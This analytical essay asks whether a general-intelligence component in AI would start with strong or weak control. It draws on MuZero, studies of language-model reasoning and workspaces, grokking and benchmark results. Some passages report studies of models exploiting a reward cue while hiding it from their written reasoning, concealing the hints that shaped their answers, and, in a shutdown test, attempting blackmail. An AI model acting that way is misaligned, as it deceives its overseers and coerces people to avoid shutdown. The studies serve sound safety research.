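The search in AlphaGo Zero uses nearly all the program's computation and makes every final decision. The network's probabilities affect which moves the search examines, so it may barely explore a good move to which the network assigns a very low probability, but no heuristic can override the search's final choice. That authority is written into the program's code, so the search would have kept it even if it had done worse than the network for a time. If someone could give the same search a world-model that covered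 everything, general intelligence would begin with full control.

AlphaGo Zero couldn't extend its world-model, because people had supplied the rules of Go. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser et al., 2020) describes DeepMind's MuZero, which removed this restriction by replacing the rules with three learned functions. One turns what the program observes into an internal state. Another predicts how an action will change that state and what reward will follow, and the third suggests moves and estimates how well things will turn out. The program searches through these internal states much as AlphaGo Zero searches through board positions. The states only have to help predict rewards, values and good moves, so they don't have to resemble a board or a screen.

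AlphaZero was given the rules of Go, chess and shogi. Its successor, MuZero, learned its own model of each game and matched AlphaZero at all three, and it also set a new record on 57 Atari video games. A planner can therefore keep its position in a system when a learned world-model replaces one that people wrote, which is one of the steps the strong route requires. But MuZero had to be trained separately for each game, so it is not an example of a planner carrying its authority from one domain into another.

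MuZero also shows that a planner can have formal control without making much difference. In Go, increasing the thinking time from a tenth of a second to 50 seconds per move raised its strength by more than 1,000 Elo points. In the Atari games, more search helped only slightly, and the program played well even when it chose moves from the learned suggestions alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues thought that those suggestions had absorbed most of the benefits of search by the end of training. Search still determined the final choice of move in Atari, but it mostly confirmed the learned suggestions.

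Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, proposed a planner-centred design with much broader ambitions in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022). In his design, a perception module estimates the current state of the world and an actor proposes a sequence of actions. A world model predicts the result, and a cost module rates it. The actor adjusts the sequence to lower the cost, the system carries out the first action or the first few, and the process starts again. The system can also react without planning, and it can train these reactions to imitate the results of planning. Another module, the configurator, prepares the others for each task.

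If training gradually made this world-model general, the planner would already have access to all of it and direct control over actions, so it would start out powerful by design. However, the cost module and the configurator would still determine the planner's goals, which amounts to interfering with its input. LeCun's proposal includes no experiments, so it gives no evidence that such a system would become general.

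### Written reasoning and the answers it leads to

Reasoning language models fall between these designs and a collection of heuristics. They write out a chain of reasoning, often long, before they answer. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 200-token answer, about 96% of its output tokens are reasoning. In that reasoning, the model can list options, predict their results and reject them, which is planning in the sense used here. Deliberation thus takes up much of the computation, but nothing in the design forces the answer to follow from it, whereas AlphaGo Zero has to play the move its search selects.

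In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic tested whether models' written reasoning includes what actually led to their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option. When the hint changed a model's answer to the suggested option, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1's 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer, so the omissions weren't simply due to brevity.

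In another experiment, the researchers trained models in environments where an unintended cue revealed which answers would earn reward. The models learned to exploit the cue on more than 99% of prompts. In five of the six environments, they mentioned it in less than 2% of their reasoning.

In such cases, something other than the stated argument helped determine the answer, much as a heuristic can interfere with a search. But the experiments measure whether a model discloses an influence, not whether its reasoning has authority. A model can also use a simple hint without reasoning, so such tests mostly cover cases that didn't need deliberation.

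METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested models with harder clues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025). When the models had to work through a clue before they could use it, they nearly always did so visibly in their written reasoning. Deliberation therefore seems to affect the answer most when the problem is too hard to solve without it. On easier questions, a model may settle on an answer before it writes any reasoning, and the reasoning may do little more than justify that answer. These experiments used models from 2025 or earlier, so newer models may differ.

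### A shared workspace inside language models

Written reasoning is only the visible part of what a model does. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar to deliberation in a model's internal activity. They drew on global workspace theory, which holds that many specialised processes in the human brain work separately and a small shared workspace makes selected information available to all of them. Most of their experiments used Claude Sonnet 4.5.

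Their method looks for concepts that the model is ready to put into words. At each layer of the network, they measured how a small change in the internal activity would affect the model's final layer, both at the current word and at later ones. They averaged this effect over a thousand varied texts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_layer

Here h_layer is the activity at the chosen layer and h_final is the activity from which the model predicts its next token. The averaging removes effects peculiar to one text. The researchers combined J with the weights that turn final activity into words, which gave them a direction in the layer's activity for every token in the model's vocabulary. If the activity points strongly in the direction for "spider", the model is disposed to output "spider" if an occasion arises, even if it never does. They use the term *J-space* for the activity that a small number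 of these directions can describe.

The J-space accounts for no more than 10% of the variation in the network's activity at any layer, and typically about 25 of its directions are active at once. It carries meaningful content only from roughly a third of the way through the network until shortly before the output. It holds even fewer separate ideas at once. When the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them were present in the J-space at any time.

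The researchers then changed the contents of the model's J-space to see what depended on them. They asked the model to complete a sentence about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The model never wrote "spider", but the concept appeared in its J-space. When they replaced it with "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 questions that required an unstated intermediate step like this one, the model gave the answer that matched the replacement in 70% of cases.

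A concept could also have representations outside the J-space that affect the answer just as much. To check this, Gurnee and colleagues found the model's wider representation of each intermediate concept and split it into parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part usually accounted for 10% to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of trials. Swapping the outside part changed the answer in 28% of trials, and in 6% when the researchers prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space.

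In one example of planning, the model had read a line of verse ending in "night" and was going to end the next line with "coming fight". When the researchers replaced "fight" with "light" in the J-space, the model wrote "morning light" instead. The word before the rhyme changed to fit the new ending, so this example meets Hanna and Ameisen's condition for backward planning. We can't tell from one couplet how often the model plans this way.

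Many other tasks bypass the J-space. After the model read a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and named Victor Hugo when asked for a famous author in that language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish.

Anthropic saw the same pattern when it removed the ten most active J-space directions across a range of layers. With the heaviest removal, accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell close to zero, but the model could still classify sentiment and answer factual multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Anthropic concludes that the J-space plays no part in most of what a language model does.

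Removing these directions also reduced the model's performance on school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out its working than when it answered directly. The researchers think the model uses the written steps to store results it would otherwise have to hold internally. If so, writing the steps is part of how the model reasons, at least on problems of this kind.

### Whether the workspace is a centre of authority

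The Spanish passage comes close to testing authority directly, because the researchers made two parts of the model represent different languages. The contents of the J-space determined the output when the model had to name the language or reason about it, but other circuits did when it only had to continue the text. The J-space therefore has authority over some tasks and very little over others, even when it contains the same information.

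The network's structure also gives these contents influence. Gurnee and colleagues found that in the middle layers, the parts of the network that process each token amplify J-space directions up to about ten times as strongly as random ones. A small group of attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, specialises in moving these contents. When the researchers switched these heads off, the model's success rate at reporting a concept they had planted in its activity fell from 54% to 9%, but its most likely next word changed at only 5% of positions in ordinary text.

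The contents of the J-space can also affect consequential decisions. In one test, the model played an assistant that discovers that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 trials. When the researchers removed concepts such as "fake" and "scenario" from the J-space, the model rarely recognised the situation as a test and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 trials.

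Even so, a workspace is not a planner. It holds information that other parts of the network can use, and the study doesn't identify a component that compares plans and puts the best one there. The study does provide some evidence that the network selects between interpretations, which is a much simpler task than choosing a course of action. When the researchers gave the model an input halfway between two country names, its early layers represented the mixture, but from about the point where the J-space becomes active, the network settled on one country or the other.

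Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, discuss how far the comparison with the brain holds. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neural version of global workspace theory, regard the study as a landmark. But they point out that the J-space has no dedicated units, since the same units carry other information, and largely lacks the self-sustaining activity found in the brain's workspace. They don't think the study fully demonstrates the sudden, all-or-none entry into the workspace that the theory predicts, although they acknowledge that the later experiments with ambiguous inputs point in that direction.

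Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model, which suggests the J-space isn't peculiar to Claude. The method is still imprecise. It finds only concepts that correspond to a single token, and Gurnee and colleagues think it captures only part of the real workspace. It could largely miss a planner that worked with concepts that have no single token.

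If general intelligence formed in a model like this and could write to the workspace, it would have considerable authority over multi-step reasoning from the start, because many circuits would already respond to what it wrote. It would not have to build new connections to each of them. Unless it wrote its reasoning down, though, it could hold only a few separate ideas at a time, far less than the "terabytes of working memory" in Ruthenis's footnote. Other circuits would still produce most of the model's routine output without its involvement.

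## Whether general intelligence arrives at a threshold or by degrees

A planner can pass its memory and authority on to general intelligence all at once only if it becomes general at a particular moment. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis argues that there is such a moment, because a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. He traces his disagreement with more optimistic researchers to this one belief. Several people who replied think that generality comes in degrees. If they are right, a planner's range and authority could grow together over many rounds of training, with no single starting point to call strong or weak.

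A threshold wouldn't guarantee a strong start either, because a minor component could cross it too. But it would make a sudden inheritance possible.

### The analogy with universal computers

Ruthenis's main analogy comes from the theory of computation. A Turing machine is an imaginary computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed list of rules. Given enough time, it can carry out any calculation an ordinary computer can. A system is *Turing-complete* if it can imitate every Turing machine. Programming languages generally are, but a pocket calculator that only adds and multiplies isn't, and a faster chip or a longer display wouldn't make it Turing-complete. There is also no higher grade of ordinary computation, since any Turing-complete system can imitate any other.

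Ruthenis also points to probability theory. A few simple requirements for consistent reasoning determine its rules, and a reasoner that breaks them makes serious mistakes. He takes this as a sign that some abilities can exist in only one form. He offers both examples to make his idea seem less strange, but neither is a proof about minds.

Ruthenis's argument about minds starts from the human ability to form concepts. People can treat a long series of chess moves as a strategy, or a mass of traders as a market. The new concept follows different rules from its parts. For example, the rules of storytelling have little to do with the rules of grammar, yet people master both. Ruthenis argues that if everything in the world can be described mathematically, people can in principle understand all of it. Some systems are too complicated to hold in mind, but he regards this as a limit on how much people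 can think about at once, which pen and paper can ease.

He adds that any capable agent would need the same ability. The world is larger than the agent's mind, so the agent has to summarise it, and it can't know in advance what kind of summary it will need next. Chemistry and geopolitics, for example, require very different concepts. An agent with a fixed set of concepts would eventually meet something it couldn't model efficiently.

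One commenter objected that the sharp line applies only to machines with unlimited memory. Real minds have limited memory and speed, which vary continuously. Accumulated knowledge also matters, and it may increase in jumps, but it doesn't divide minds into two classes. Another commenter pointed out that conscious reasoning is flexible but can reliably follow a program for only tens of steps.

Ruthenis can answer that no physical computer has unlimited memory, and programmers still find it useful to call their languages Turing-complete. This defends the analogy but makes it less informative about power, because what a system could do with unlimited time and memory doesn't tell us how much it will do in a short time. A person with a pencil could carry out every calculation of a modern chess engine, but wouldn't live long enough to finish a game.

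### Planning with any concept

Ruthenis agrees that Turing-completeness alone wouldn't make a system intelligent. A Turing-complete system could represent anything, but it would also need a planner that could use whatever it represented. He thinks the planner's ability to do this is all-or-nothing because the ability to represent anything is all-or-nothing.

Suppose a system builds an entirely new region of its world-model. If its planner has only learned to handle older concepts, it can't use the new ones until practice or further training provides suitable heuristics. A general planner could use them immediately. Ruthenis illustrates this with tic-tac-toe, where a person sees the value of the centre square from the rules alone, before imagining any games. He argues that an animal learns differently when it finds a strange fruit. Tasting the fruit gives the animal both a concept of it and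 a heuristic about whether to eat it, at once.

He also thinks the two abilities depend on each other. A system gains little from inventing concepts its planner can't use, and a general planner has little advantage if it gets no new concepts. If so, the two abilities might well appear together.

This dependence is a problem for his account, because gradient descent is greedy and would struggle to build two complicated mechanisms if each was useless without the other. Ruthenis's replies contain a possible way out. He suggests that a system first accumulates a critical mass of heuristics and concepts, and that some part which coordinates them then becomes a "weird machine", a computer security term for a program that can perform computations its designers never intended when given unexpected inputs. Generality would then begin as a by-product, and training would only have to start exploiting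 it.

That part might be the planner or another possible ancestor he lists, such as the channel through which heuristics communicate. Either way, the system would be unskilled at using its new generality, because training would not yet have exploited it.

A planner could also incorporate a new concept partially. The delivery firm's planner might treat a quarrel between a driver and a depot manager like a closed road, and stop sending that driver to that depot. This would be useful and require no understanding of quarrels. If the planner later learned that quarrels end, it might try the route again after a week. It could keep improving in this way for a long time before its plans included asking the two people to talk. Ruthenis could reply that everything before that last step is still the work of heuristics. Even so, the firm would see its system handle more and more of the problem, with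 no obvious point at which it became generally intelligent. A planner like the Sokoban network's, whose search and world-model are partly the same thing, would probably also have to grow piecemeal.

### A threshold already crossed

The longest exchange under the post is with a commenter called cfoster0, who thinks that if there is a threshold, it is very low and existing systems crossed it long ago. Turing-completeness is surprisingly easy to achieve. For example, Rule 110 is a row of cells, each on or off, where each cell repeatedly updates based on its own state and those of its two neighbours. This is enough for universal computation, but a universal system can still need enormous effort before it does anything useful.

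cfoster0 asked where exactly the threshold was supposed to lie. It might lie in a mind's architecture, meaning the basic arrangement of memory and control. Computers have had a universal architecture for decades, and many animals seem to have one that is about as general as ours. It might instead lie in the algorithm that the architecture runs. But general algorithms also exist already, and they have been disappointing. cfoster0's main example is AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable model of its environment and plans with all of them. AIXI is as general as anyone could wish, but no computer could run it in full, and practical approximations haven't brought gains to match their generality.

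That leaves content, the concepts and heuristics a mind has learned. cfoster0 thinks nearly all useful progress happens here. Content accumulates gradually, and developers already have experience supervising systems while those systems acquire it.

Ruthenis replied that a general algorithm is useful only when it has a complicated world-model and many heuristics. A small network does better with narrow methods, so it would never learn the general one. He also argued that if general intelligence were simple and could work without much knowledge, hand-written AI programs would have achieved it in the last century. cfoster0 answered that a low threshold doesn't make abilities easy to acquire once a system has crossed it. Hand-written programs also succeeded at many tasks, including proving theorems and scheduling, but people stopped calling them AI.

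Their positions then moved closer. cfoster0 agreed that general algorithms need rich content, and pointed out that many animals might therefore already have the algorithm but lack the content. Ruthenis said he could grant that, because a weak general intelligence is very hard to distinguish from a large collection of learned skills.

If a general algorithm can go almost unused in an animal, crossing the threshold changes little by itself, and most of the change comes later, as the content the algorithm works with improves. Whether that change is gradual depends on how fast the content accumulates and how much control over behavior the algorithm already has. Even a planner that had long been general in principle and in charge could become powerful abruptly if training gave it a much better world-model.

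cfoster0's other argument is historical. People once thought that logic, strategic games, language and art each required some core of general intelligence, and engineers then built systems that could do them without one. This has happened often enough to make another hidden core seem less likely. It doesn't rule one out, since each success removed only one item from the list, and the remaining items might be the ones that need it.

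### A threshold without a jump

The commenter who doubted that gradient descent could give a component more computation agreed that universality is binary, but expected no jump in capability when a system reaches it. In his view, universality appears when some underlying quantity, such as the complexity and generality of the system's heuristics, passes a certain level. That quantity and the abilities that depend on it rise fairly smoothly. He thought it plausible that the language models of 2023 were already universal.

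Ruthenis answered that universality makes a system self-sustaining. Until a system is universal, something outside it has to correct its heuristics whenever it enters a new domain. After that, it can invent a concept, use it to invent another, and continue without help. Its main method of thinking changes from applying stored heuristics to building on its own ideas.

The commenter accepted that this could create a new feedback loop. But AI already helps researchers build better AI, which then helps them more, and he saw no clear reason why the new loop should be much stronger. He also noted that the argument had shifted from a jump in capability to a jump in its rate of growth, although a large enough change in the rate would have many of the same consequences.

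For the new loop to be much stronger, Ruthenis said, existing data would have to contain enough information for many discoveries that people haven't yet made. A system could then make them by thinking, which is faster than running experiments. His evidence is that narrow AI systems predict the shapes of proteins better than any method people devised by hand, which suggests that the data supported better methods all along. This is a fair example of unexploited information, but the systems that exploited it were narrow, and scientists had spent decades determining protein structures by experiment before there was enough data to learn from. Other fields may have no comparable collection.

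A third commenter proposed a simple mathematical picture, the geometric series, in which a smooth change and a sharp threshold coexist. Suppose that an initial batch of ideas is worth a, and that each round of thinking produces new ideas worth r times those of the round before. The total is

a + ar + ar² + ar³ + … = a / (1 − r)

as long as r is below 1. The commenter gave only the numbers, and the interpretation in terms of ideas is one way to read them. When r is 0.5, the total is 2a. It rises to 2.5a at 0.6, about 3.3a at 0.7, 5a at 0.8 and 10a at 0.9. Equal steps in r therefore bring larger and larger gains. At r = 1, the sum diverges, which means that it grows beyond any limit if the rounds continue.

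The commenter compared this to a nuclear chain reaction but wasn't sure where criticality, the point at which a reaction just sustains itself, would fit. In the series, it is r = 1, where each round adds as much as the last. This partly supports Ruthenis, because there is a dividing line and systems on either side of it develop very differently. It also supports his critics, because nothing special happens to r at that line and the difference takes time to appear. The next table gives the total, in multiples of a, after different numbers of rounds.

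| r | After 10 rounds | After 50 rounds | If the rounds never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 6.5 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 10 | 50 | No limit |
| 1.1 | 15.9 | About 1,164 | No limit |

After ten rounds, a system just above the threshold has produced about two and a half times as much as one just below it, which people might easily mistake for ordinary progress. After fifty rounds, it has produced more than a hundred times as much. Observers have much longer to notice the difference if a round takes a month than if it takes a second.

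r would probably also depend on internal resources and authority. A component with a large working memory can hold more of its earlier ideas while it looks for the next one. But a component has little chance to build on its ideas if it runs only a few times a day and a heuristic usually discards its conclusions. So if the two versions of the delivery system became general in the same way, the one whose planner was in charge might already be above the line, while the other stayed below it until training gave its planner more time and influence. On this reading, whether general intelligence starts strong or weak depends largely on the value of r when it forms.

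The series is only an illustration. A real r would vary between subjects and probably fall as a system used up the easier discoveries. The sum could then grow quickly at first and level off later.

### What human evolution can settle

Both sides appeal to human evolution. Ruthenis relies on the gap between people and other animals. Octopuses and apes have specialised abilities, and people can work out how they make decisions, but no animal can do this for people. If intelligence were only a collection of separate skills, he would expect animals to do clever things that people couldn't understand, and people to have more trouble with unfamiliar subjects than they do.

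cfoster0 thinks that language and culture explain the gap. The world was as incomprehensible to early humans as to any other species. Language then allowed people to pool what they learned and pass it on, and after enough generations they had concepts and instruments that no individual could have invented. The change looks sudden only beside the much longer history of life. Another commenter, drawing on two books by Joseph Henrich, who studies cultural evolution, adds that people seem to have built up their ability to handle abstract problems gradually. Early language helped with a slightly wider range of problems than other apes could manage, and writing extended the range again.

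Ruthenis asks why, in that case, so few species have even a simple culture. He suspects that some initial mental ability had to come first, after which genes and culture drove changes in each other. One commenter suggested hands as another possible trigger, because they are so well suited to tools that they made intelligence worth more to our ancestors than to most animals. Ruthenis also argues that language and culture in the full sense already require general intelligence, so he considers the two explanations equivalent. This makes his theory hard to test against human history, because any evidence that culture was important also counts as evidence for general intelligence.

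Human generality is also uneven. The article *General intelligence* says that people learn to walk more easily than they learn calculus, although calculus is objectively simpler. It says people are general enough to work out special relativity and build skyscrapers without an inborn ability for either, but are not perfectly general. One of Ruthenis's supporters in the thread accepts the threshold and thinks people are only just above it, since becoming an aeronautical engineer takes years of education.

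The long delay between modern brains and civilisation is the clearest evidence here about whether general intelligence starts strong or weak. If human general intelligence did form at a threshold, it started weak in most practical respects, because instincts still controlled much of people's behaviour and they had almost no accumulated knowledge. But on cfoster0's account, the delay happened because culture had to accumulate, and a language model receives much of that culture during training. So although this account gives the most gradual picture of human history, it gives little reason to expect a similar delay in AI.

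### Sudden changes in training

Experiments on neural networks provide more direct evidence about sudden change. Ruthenis compares the arrival of general intelligence to *grokking*, in which a network improves abruptly after a long period without visible progress. He writes that training gradually builds some machinery, and the network becomes sharply more capable when that machinery is complete. He thinks general intelligence could be the most extreme case.

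Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) described the effect in *Grokking*. They trained small networks on arithmetic-like tables with some of the entries missing. One network memorised nearly all of the entries it saw within about 1,000 training steps, but took close to a million steps to get the missing ones right and behave as though it had learned the rule.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability*, examined how a network came to improve suddenly on new examples. The network learned to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours do on a clock, by representing them as positions on circles and combining rotations. The researchers designed measurements that separated this method from memorised answers. The method grew steadily while the network still performed badly on new examples, and the sudden improvement came later, as training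 removed the memorised answers.

This resembles a weak start on a very small scale. The network contained a mechanism that could solve every example, but memorised responses interfered with its output, and performance jumped when that interference stopped. The result supports Ruthenis's claim that outside observers can miss a gradual build-up, and it also shows that someone who knows what to measure can detect one. It doesn't show that general intelligence is a mechanism of this kind, because clock arithmetic has one short, exact method for a network to find, and critics doubt that intelligence does.

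Some apparent jumps in ability come from how people score results, as *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues. Suppose a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with probability p. If a test gives credit only when all ten are correct, and errors are independent, the model's expected score is p¹⁰. That is about 0.1% when p is 0.5, 11% when p is 0.8, 35% when p is 0.9 and 90% when p is 0.99. Someone who saw only the scores would think the ability had appeared suddenly, although the model's accuracy on each token had been rising steadily. When the researchers gave partial credit, many apparently sudden improvements became smooth.

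A strict, all-or-nothing score can still be the one that matters in practice. A delivery plan with ten essential steps fails if one goes wrong, even if the other nine work. So a planner's influence on the world could rise abruptly even if its skill rose smoothly. Its authority could also rise abruptly if training favoured the planner only once its complete plans beat the heuristics.

The studies of planning itself suggest gradual growth. The Sokoban network's plans became easier to read during early training, and Hanna and Ameisen's mid-sized language models planned too weakly to do it reliably. Planning machinery can therefore exist at partial strength, which would be unexpected if planning were strictly all-or-nothing. These results concern narrow planning, so they can't rule out a later jump to generality.

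### Whether current models are general

In 2023, Ruthenis believed that language models had no general intelligence. He gave the example of a prompt that defines the nonsense word "vulpnftj" as −1 and asks for 3 plus vulpnftj. A model correctly answers 2, although it has presumably never seen the word. Ruthenis suggested that the model has a ready-made arithmetic procedure and fills in its empty slots for names and values. Other procedures have larger slots, such as the type of equation to solve, and still broader ones are for doing mathematics or philosophy. In his view, a model can combine these procedures to respond sensibly to almost any prompt without ever creating a new one.

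Psychologists distinguish *crystallised intelligence* (using knowledge and skills a person already has) from *fluid intelligence* (reasoning about unfamiliar problems). According to Ruthenis, language models had a huge amount of crystallised intelligence and no fluid intelligence. He put the chance that GPT-4 was an exception below 2%. He was less sure about the future, and gave about a 70% chance that existing training methods, or obvious variations on them, would never produce general intelligence.

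One commenter predicted that a good test would find modest fluid intelligence in the models of the time, and that this intelligence would then increase more or less continuously. Another expected generality to come gradually from language models connected to tools and long-term memory. Such a system could read about an unfamiliar subject, try things out and store what it learned.

A test that would decide between these views is difficult to design. A model may play a new game well only because the game is similar to others it knows. Ruthenis considered training a model only on what people knew up to some date, then asking it to reproduce later discoveries. If the discoveries came soon after that date, the model might succeed by combining two existing ideas from distant fields, which is easier for a system that has read about every field than for a human specialist. If they came much later,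 most people would fail as well.

In a later reply, he described a better version. The researchers would choose an obscure branch of mathematics with few practical uses, remove several decades of its results from the training data, and guide the model through them one small step at a time. No step would require genius, but the last results would be too far from the starting point to reach in one step. The model would have to form new concepts and use them to form others. This would test roughly the process that r measures in the geometric series.

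ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, comes closer to the tic-tac-toe example than most tests. It puts a system into unfamiliar game-like environments, and the system has to discover how each one works. Humans can solve all of them. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score among leading models, 0.50%. The foundation reported 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 in July. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the Standard harness, which the foundation uses for like-for-like comparisons. A harness is the software that connects a model to a test and manages what the model can see and remember.

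These results make it hard to argue that language models have no fluid intelligence in the ordinary sense. They are less informative about whether there is a threshold. Scores rose from almost nothing to well over half in six months, which looks like a jump, but one model scored 30% in between. The scores also came from different models made by two companies, and small improvements in exploring and remembering might together raise the score a lot. The test allows trial and error, so a good score doesn't show that a model could have worked out a strategy from the rules alone. Ruthenis could argue that the newer models have acquired a broad, ready-made procedure for exploring strange games.

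GPT-6 Astra's score also depended heavily on the system around the model. On the same day, the same model reached 99.9% with a different harness that used features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, the text it has available to work with. Its apparent generality therefore depended partly on how well the surrounding system handled memory, which makes it harder to infer from a score whether a general component is present.

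Unsolved mathematics is a harder test of originality, because the answers can't be in the training data. In the official run of Epoch AI's FrontierMath test on open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, AI solved 2 of 68. That low rate is a poor guide to the limits of newer systems. In October 2026, OpenAI published *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, with 722 mathematical manuscripts from an unreleased model, many including proofs that a computer can check. OpenAI says results without such proofs could contain errors.

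In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis cited the absence of scientific breakthroughs as some evidence that the models' ideas were stale variations on existing ones. That evidence is much weaker now. He could still be right that models only recombine existing ideas, because a proof of an open problem may consist entirely of known techniques in a new arrangement. But much human mathematics does too, and a critic of his post had already asked how he knew that people were generally intelligent. He cited introspection, the theoretical argument, and the lack of anything that people had proved unable to model. If a model's discoveries don't count as evidence of general intelligence because they might be recombinations, it's unclear why most people's discoveries should.

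He remained sceptical in *A Bear Case* (2025), where he expected language models to keep improving, but increasingly in ways that didn't make them generally smarter. He thought AGI would need a different approach, which would probably come in the 2030s. The ARC-AGI-3 scores and the mathematics count against his expectation of narrow improvement. They don't directly test his prediction about AGI, because a system could do well at both and still be unable to build a long chain of its own concepts across many subjects.

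## Unused capability and how long a weak beginning would last

A weak start would make little practical difference if the weak period ended within hours. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, Ruthenis gives a reason to expect this, an "agency overhang". The language models of 2023 were already highly skilled, but developers had barely trained them to pursue goals. If someone found out how to encourage general intelligence even slightly, the first general component would form in a network with far more computation and training than the component needed. Ruthenis expects it to surpass human reasoning by as much as he thinks the models' instincts surpass human instincts, and to show its full power within a few training steps of forming.

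### The abilities that were missing

Ruthenis took the premise about agency from a 2022 post by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist, who suggested that autonomy might be the missing ingredient of AGI. The post lists things that any AGI should be able to do and that the models of the time generally couldn't:

- act over months or years while taking in something like continuous video
- remember particular experiences from long ago when they become relevant
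- keep or forget information in a way that serves its goals
- reinterpret old experiences in the light of new evidence
- update its world-model while it works, so that after learning that a war has ended it acts accordingly in every context
- make these changes to itself without damaging what it already knows
- keep the wider situation in mind during a task, as a person can stop playing a video game when something more important comes up
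- hold on to the same high-level goals when its surroundings change

The models lacked these abilities largely because developers had never trained for them. A model's weights stayed fixed after training, so in use the model could learn only what fitted into its short-term memory. OpenAI's GPT-3 retained nothing between conversations. Reinforcement learning came closer to training these abilities, but training usually stopped once a system reached its best performance, and it seldom required the system to keep learning new things while retaining old ones.

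The post says the gap could make AGI arrive later or sooner. Autonomy might require very different methods, which would delay AGI, or only a few simple tricks that nobody had looked for, much as new network designs suddenly solved hard problems with images and text. The post doesn't predict a jump to superhuman ability. Ruthenis adds that whatever finally supplies the missing ingredient will also make available everything the models have learned in the meantime.

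This treats autonomy and general intelligence as nearly the same thing, and they may not be. Most of the list concerns memory. People who can't form new long-term memories can still reason about unfamiliar problems, so a model that forgets every conversation could contain a general component too. A company could also meet much of the list by giving a pre-general system a database and a fixed set of goals. Removing a limit on autonomy might therefore let a system use a lot of existing skill without any new component forming.

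### How an overhang would shorten the weak period

A toy model shows how quickly a weak start could turn into a strong one. Suppose that a general component determines a share s of the system's decisions, and that each training step multiplies its odds, s / (1 − s), by a factor g. To get from an initial share s₀ to half of all decisions, it needs

n = ln((1 − s₀) / s₀) / ln g

steps. The next table assumes that the component starts with 1% of decisions and that a training step takes one minute. All the numbers are invented.

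| Growth in the odds per step | Steps to reach half of all decisions | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | About 11 | 11 minutes |
| 1% | About 460 | Under 8 hours |
| 0.01% | About 46,000 | About 32 days |

A component with a strong start would make at least half of the decisions from the beginning, so the last column shows how much time a weak start adds. Engineers who tested the system once a week would probably miss the weak period in the first two cases, but they would have about four chances to notice it in the third. The starting share matters little, since starting with 0.01% of decisions instead of 1% only doubles the number of steps.

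Control alone wouldn't make the component powerful. If it had to learn chemistry, law and programming after it took over, people would still have plenty of time. But with a large overhang, the network would already contain most of what the component needed. In a later discussion, Ruthenis said this is why he expects an AI with the right design to skip the long delay that came before human civilisation.

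### Skill, computation and control

Ruthenis does not distinguish between three quantities that could vary separately. One is stored skill, the knowledge and abilities already in the network that a general component could use. Stored skill limits how capable the system can be immediately after the change. Some of it may be hard to use, since heuristics can contain knowledge that a planner cannot read.

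Another is surplus computation, the training computation developers used beyond the minimum a general component needs. Nobody knows that minimum, so the size of the surplus is also unknown. A large surplus doesn't necessarily mean a highly skilled component, because past training improved whatever the loss rewarded. Training to predict text, for example, may have made the network very good at that without improving its general reasoning. But the component would certainly inherit a large network to grow in, and developers could keep training it on the same hardware.

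The remaining quantity, g in the toy model, is the speed at which training can shift control to the general component. It depends on how much that component currently lowers the loss, so stored skill can weaken the overhang argument. If the delivery firm's heuristics already get 98 of every 100 decisions right, a general component can improve only the other two, and a greedy training process would do little to increase its control. Control would shift quickly mainly if developers trained the system on tasks where its heuristics often fail, such as long or unfamiliar ones.

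The first general component would become far superhuman within a few steps only if the network had a great deal of stored skill and control shifted very fast. If control shifted slowly, the same skill would appear over months or years. If control shifted fast but the network had less stored skill, capability would jump quickly to a level not far above the old one.

### What followed when developers trained for reasoning

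In 2023, a commenter asked Ruthenis whether the many attempts to build agents from language models would use up much of the overhang. Another commenter thought they had used hardly any of it, because almost none of the attempts worked and few people had tried seriously to improve the models' memory or their ability to manage their own tasks. The second commenter also expected a jump, though perhaps a less sharp one, since an agent might partly work before it worked well.

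Developers have since made a much more serious attempt by training language models to reason in writing, and then to carry out long tasks with tools. This training encourages planning in models that are already very skilled, so it is at least a partial test of the argument.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks on one scale. The best score was 130.0 in June 2024, and OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, raised it to 142.7 in December. That is a rate of about 26 points a year. Epoch scored GPT-6 Astra at 167 in September 2026, so the rate after o1 was about 14 points a year. These rates are calculated from Epoch's tables, which differ slightly between editions.

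The index rose unusually fast when reasoning training arrived. At the later rate, it would have gained about 7 points in those six months, so the surplus of nearly 6 points is worth about five months of progress. *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, an undated analysis by Epoch, estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024, about 90% faster than before, which implies an earlier rate of about 8 points a year. Measured against that slower rate, the surplus is larger and worth a little over a year of progress. Some of it may be due to other improvements made at the same time, and an interval that ends with a record-breaking model will always look steep. Even a full year of extra progress is far less than the argument predicts for the first general component.

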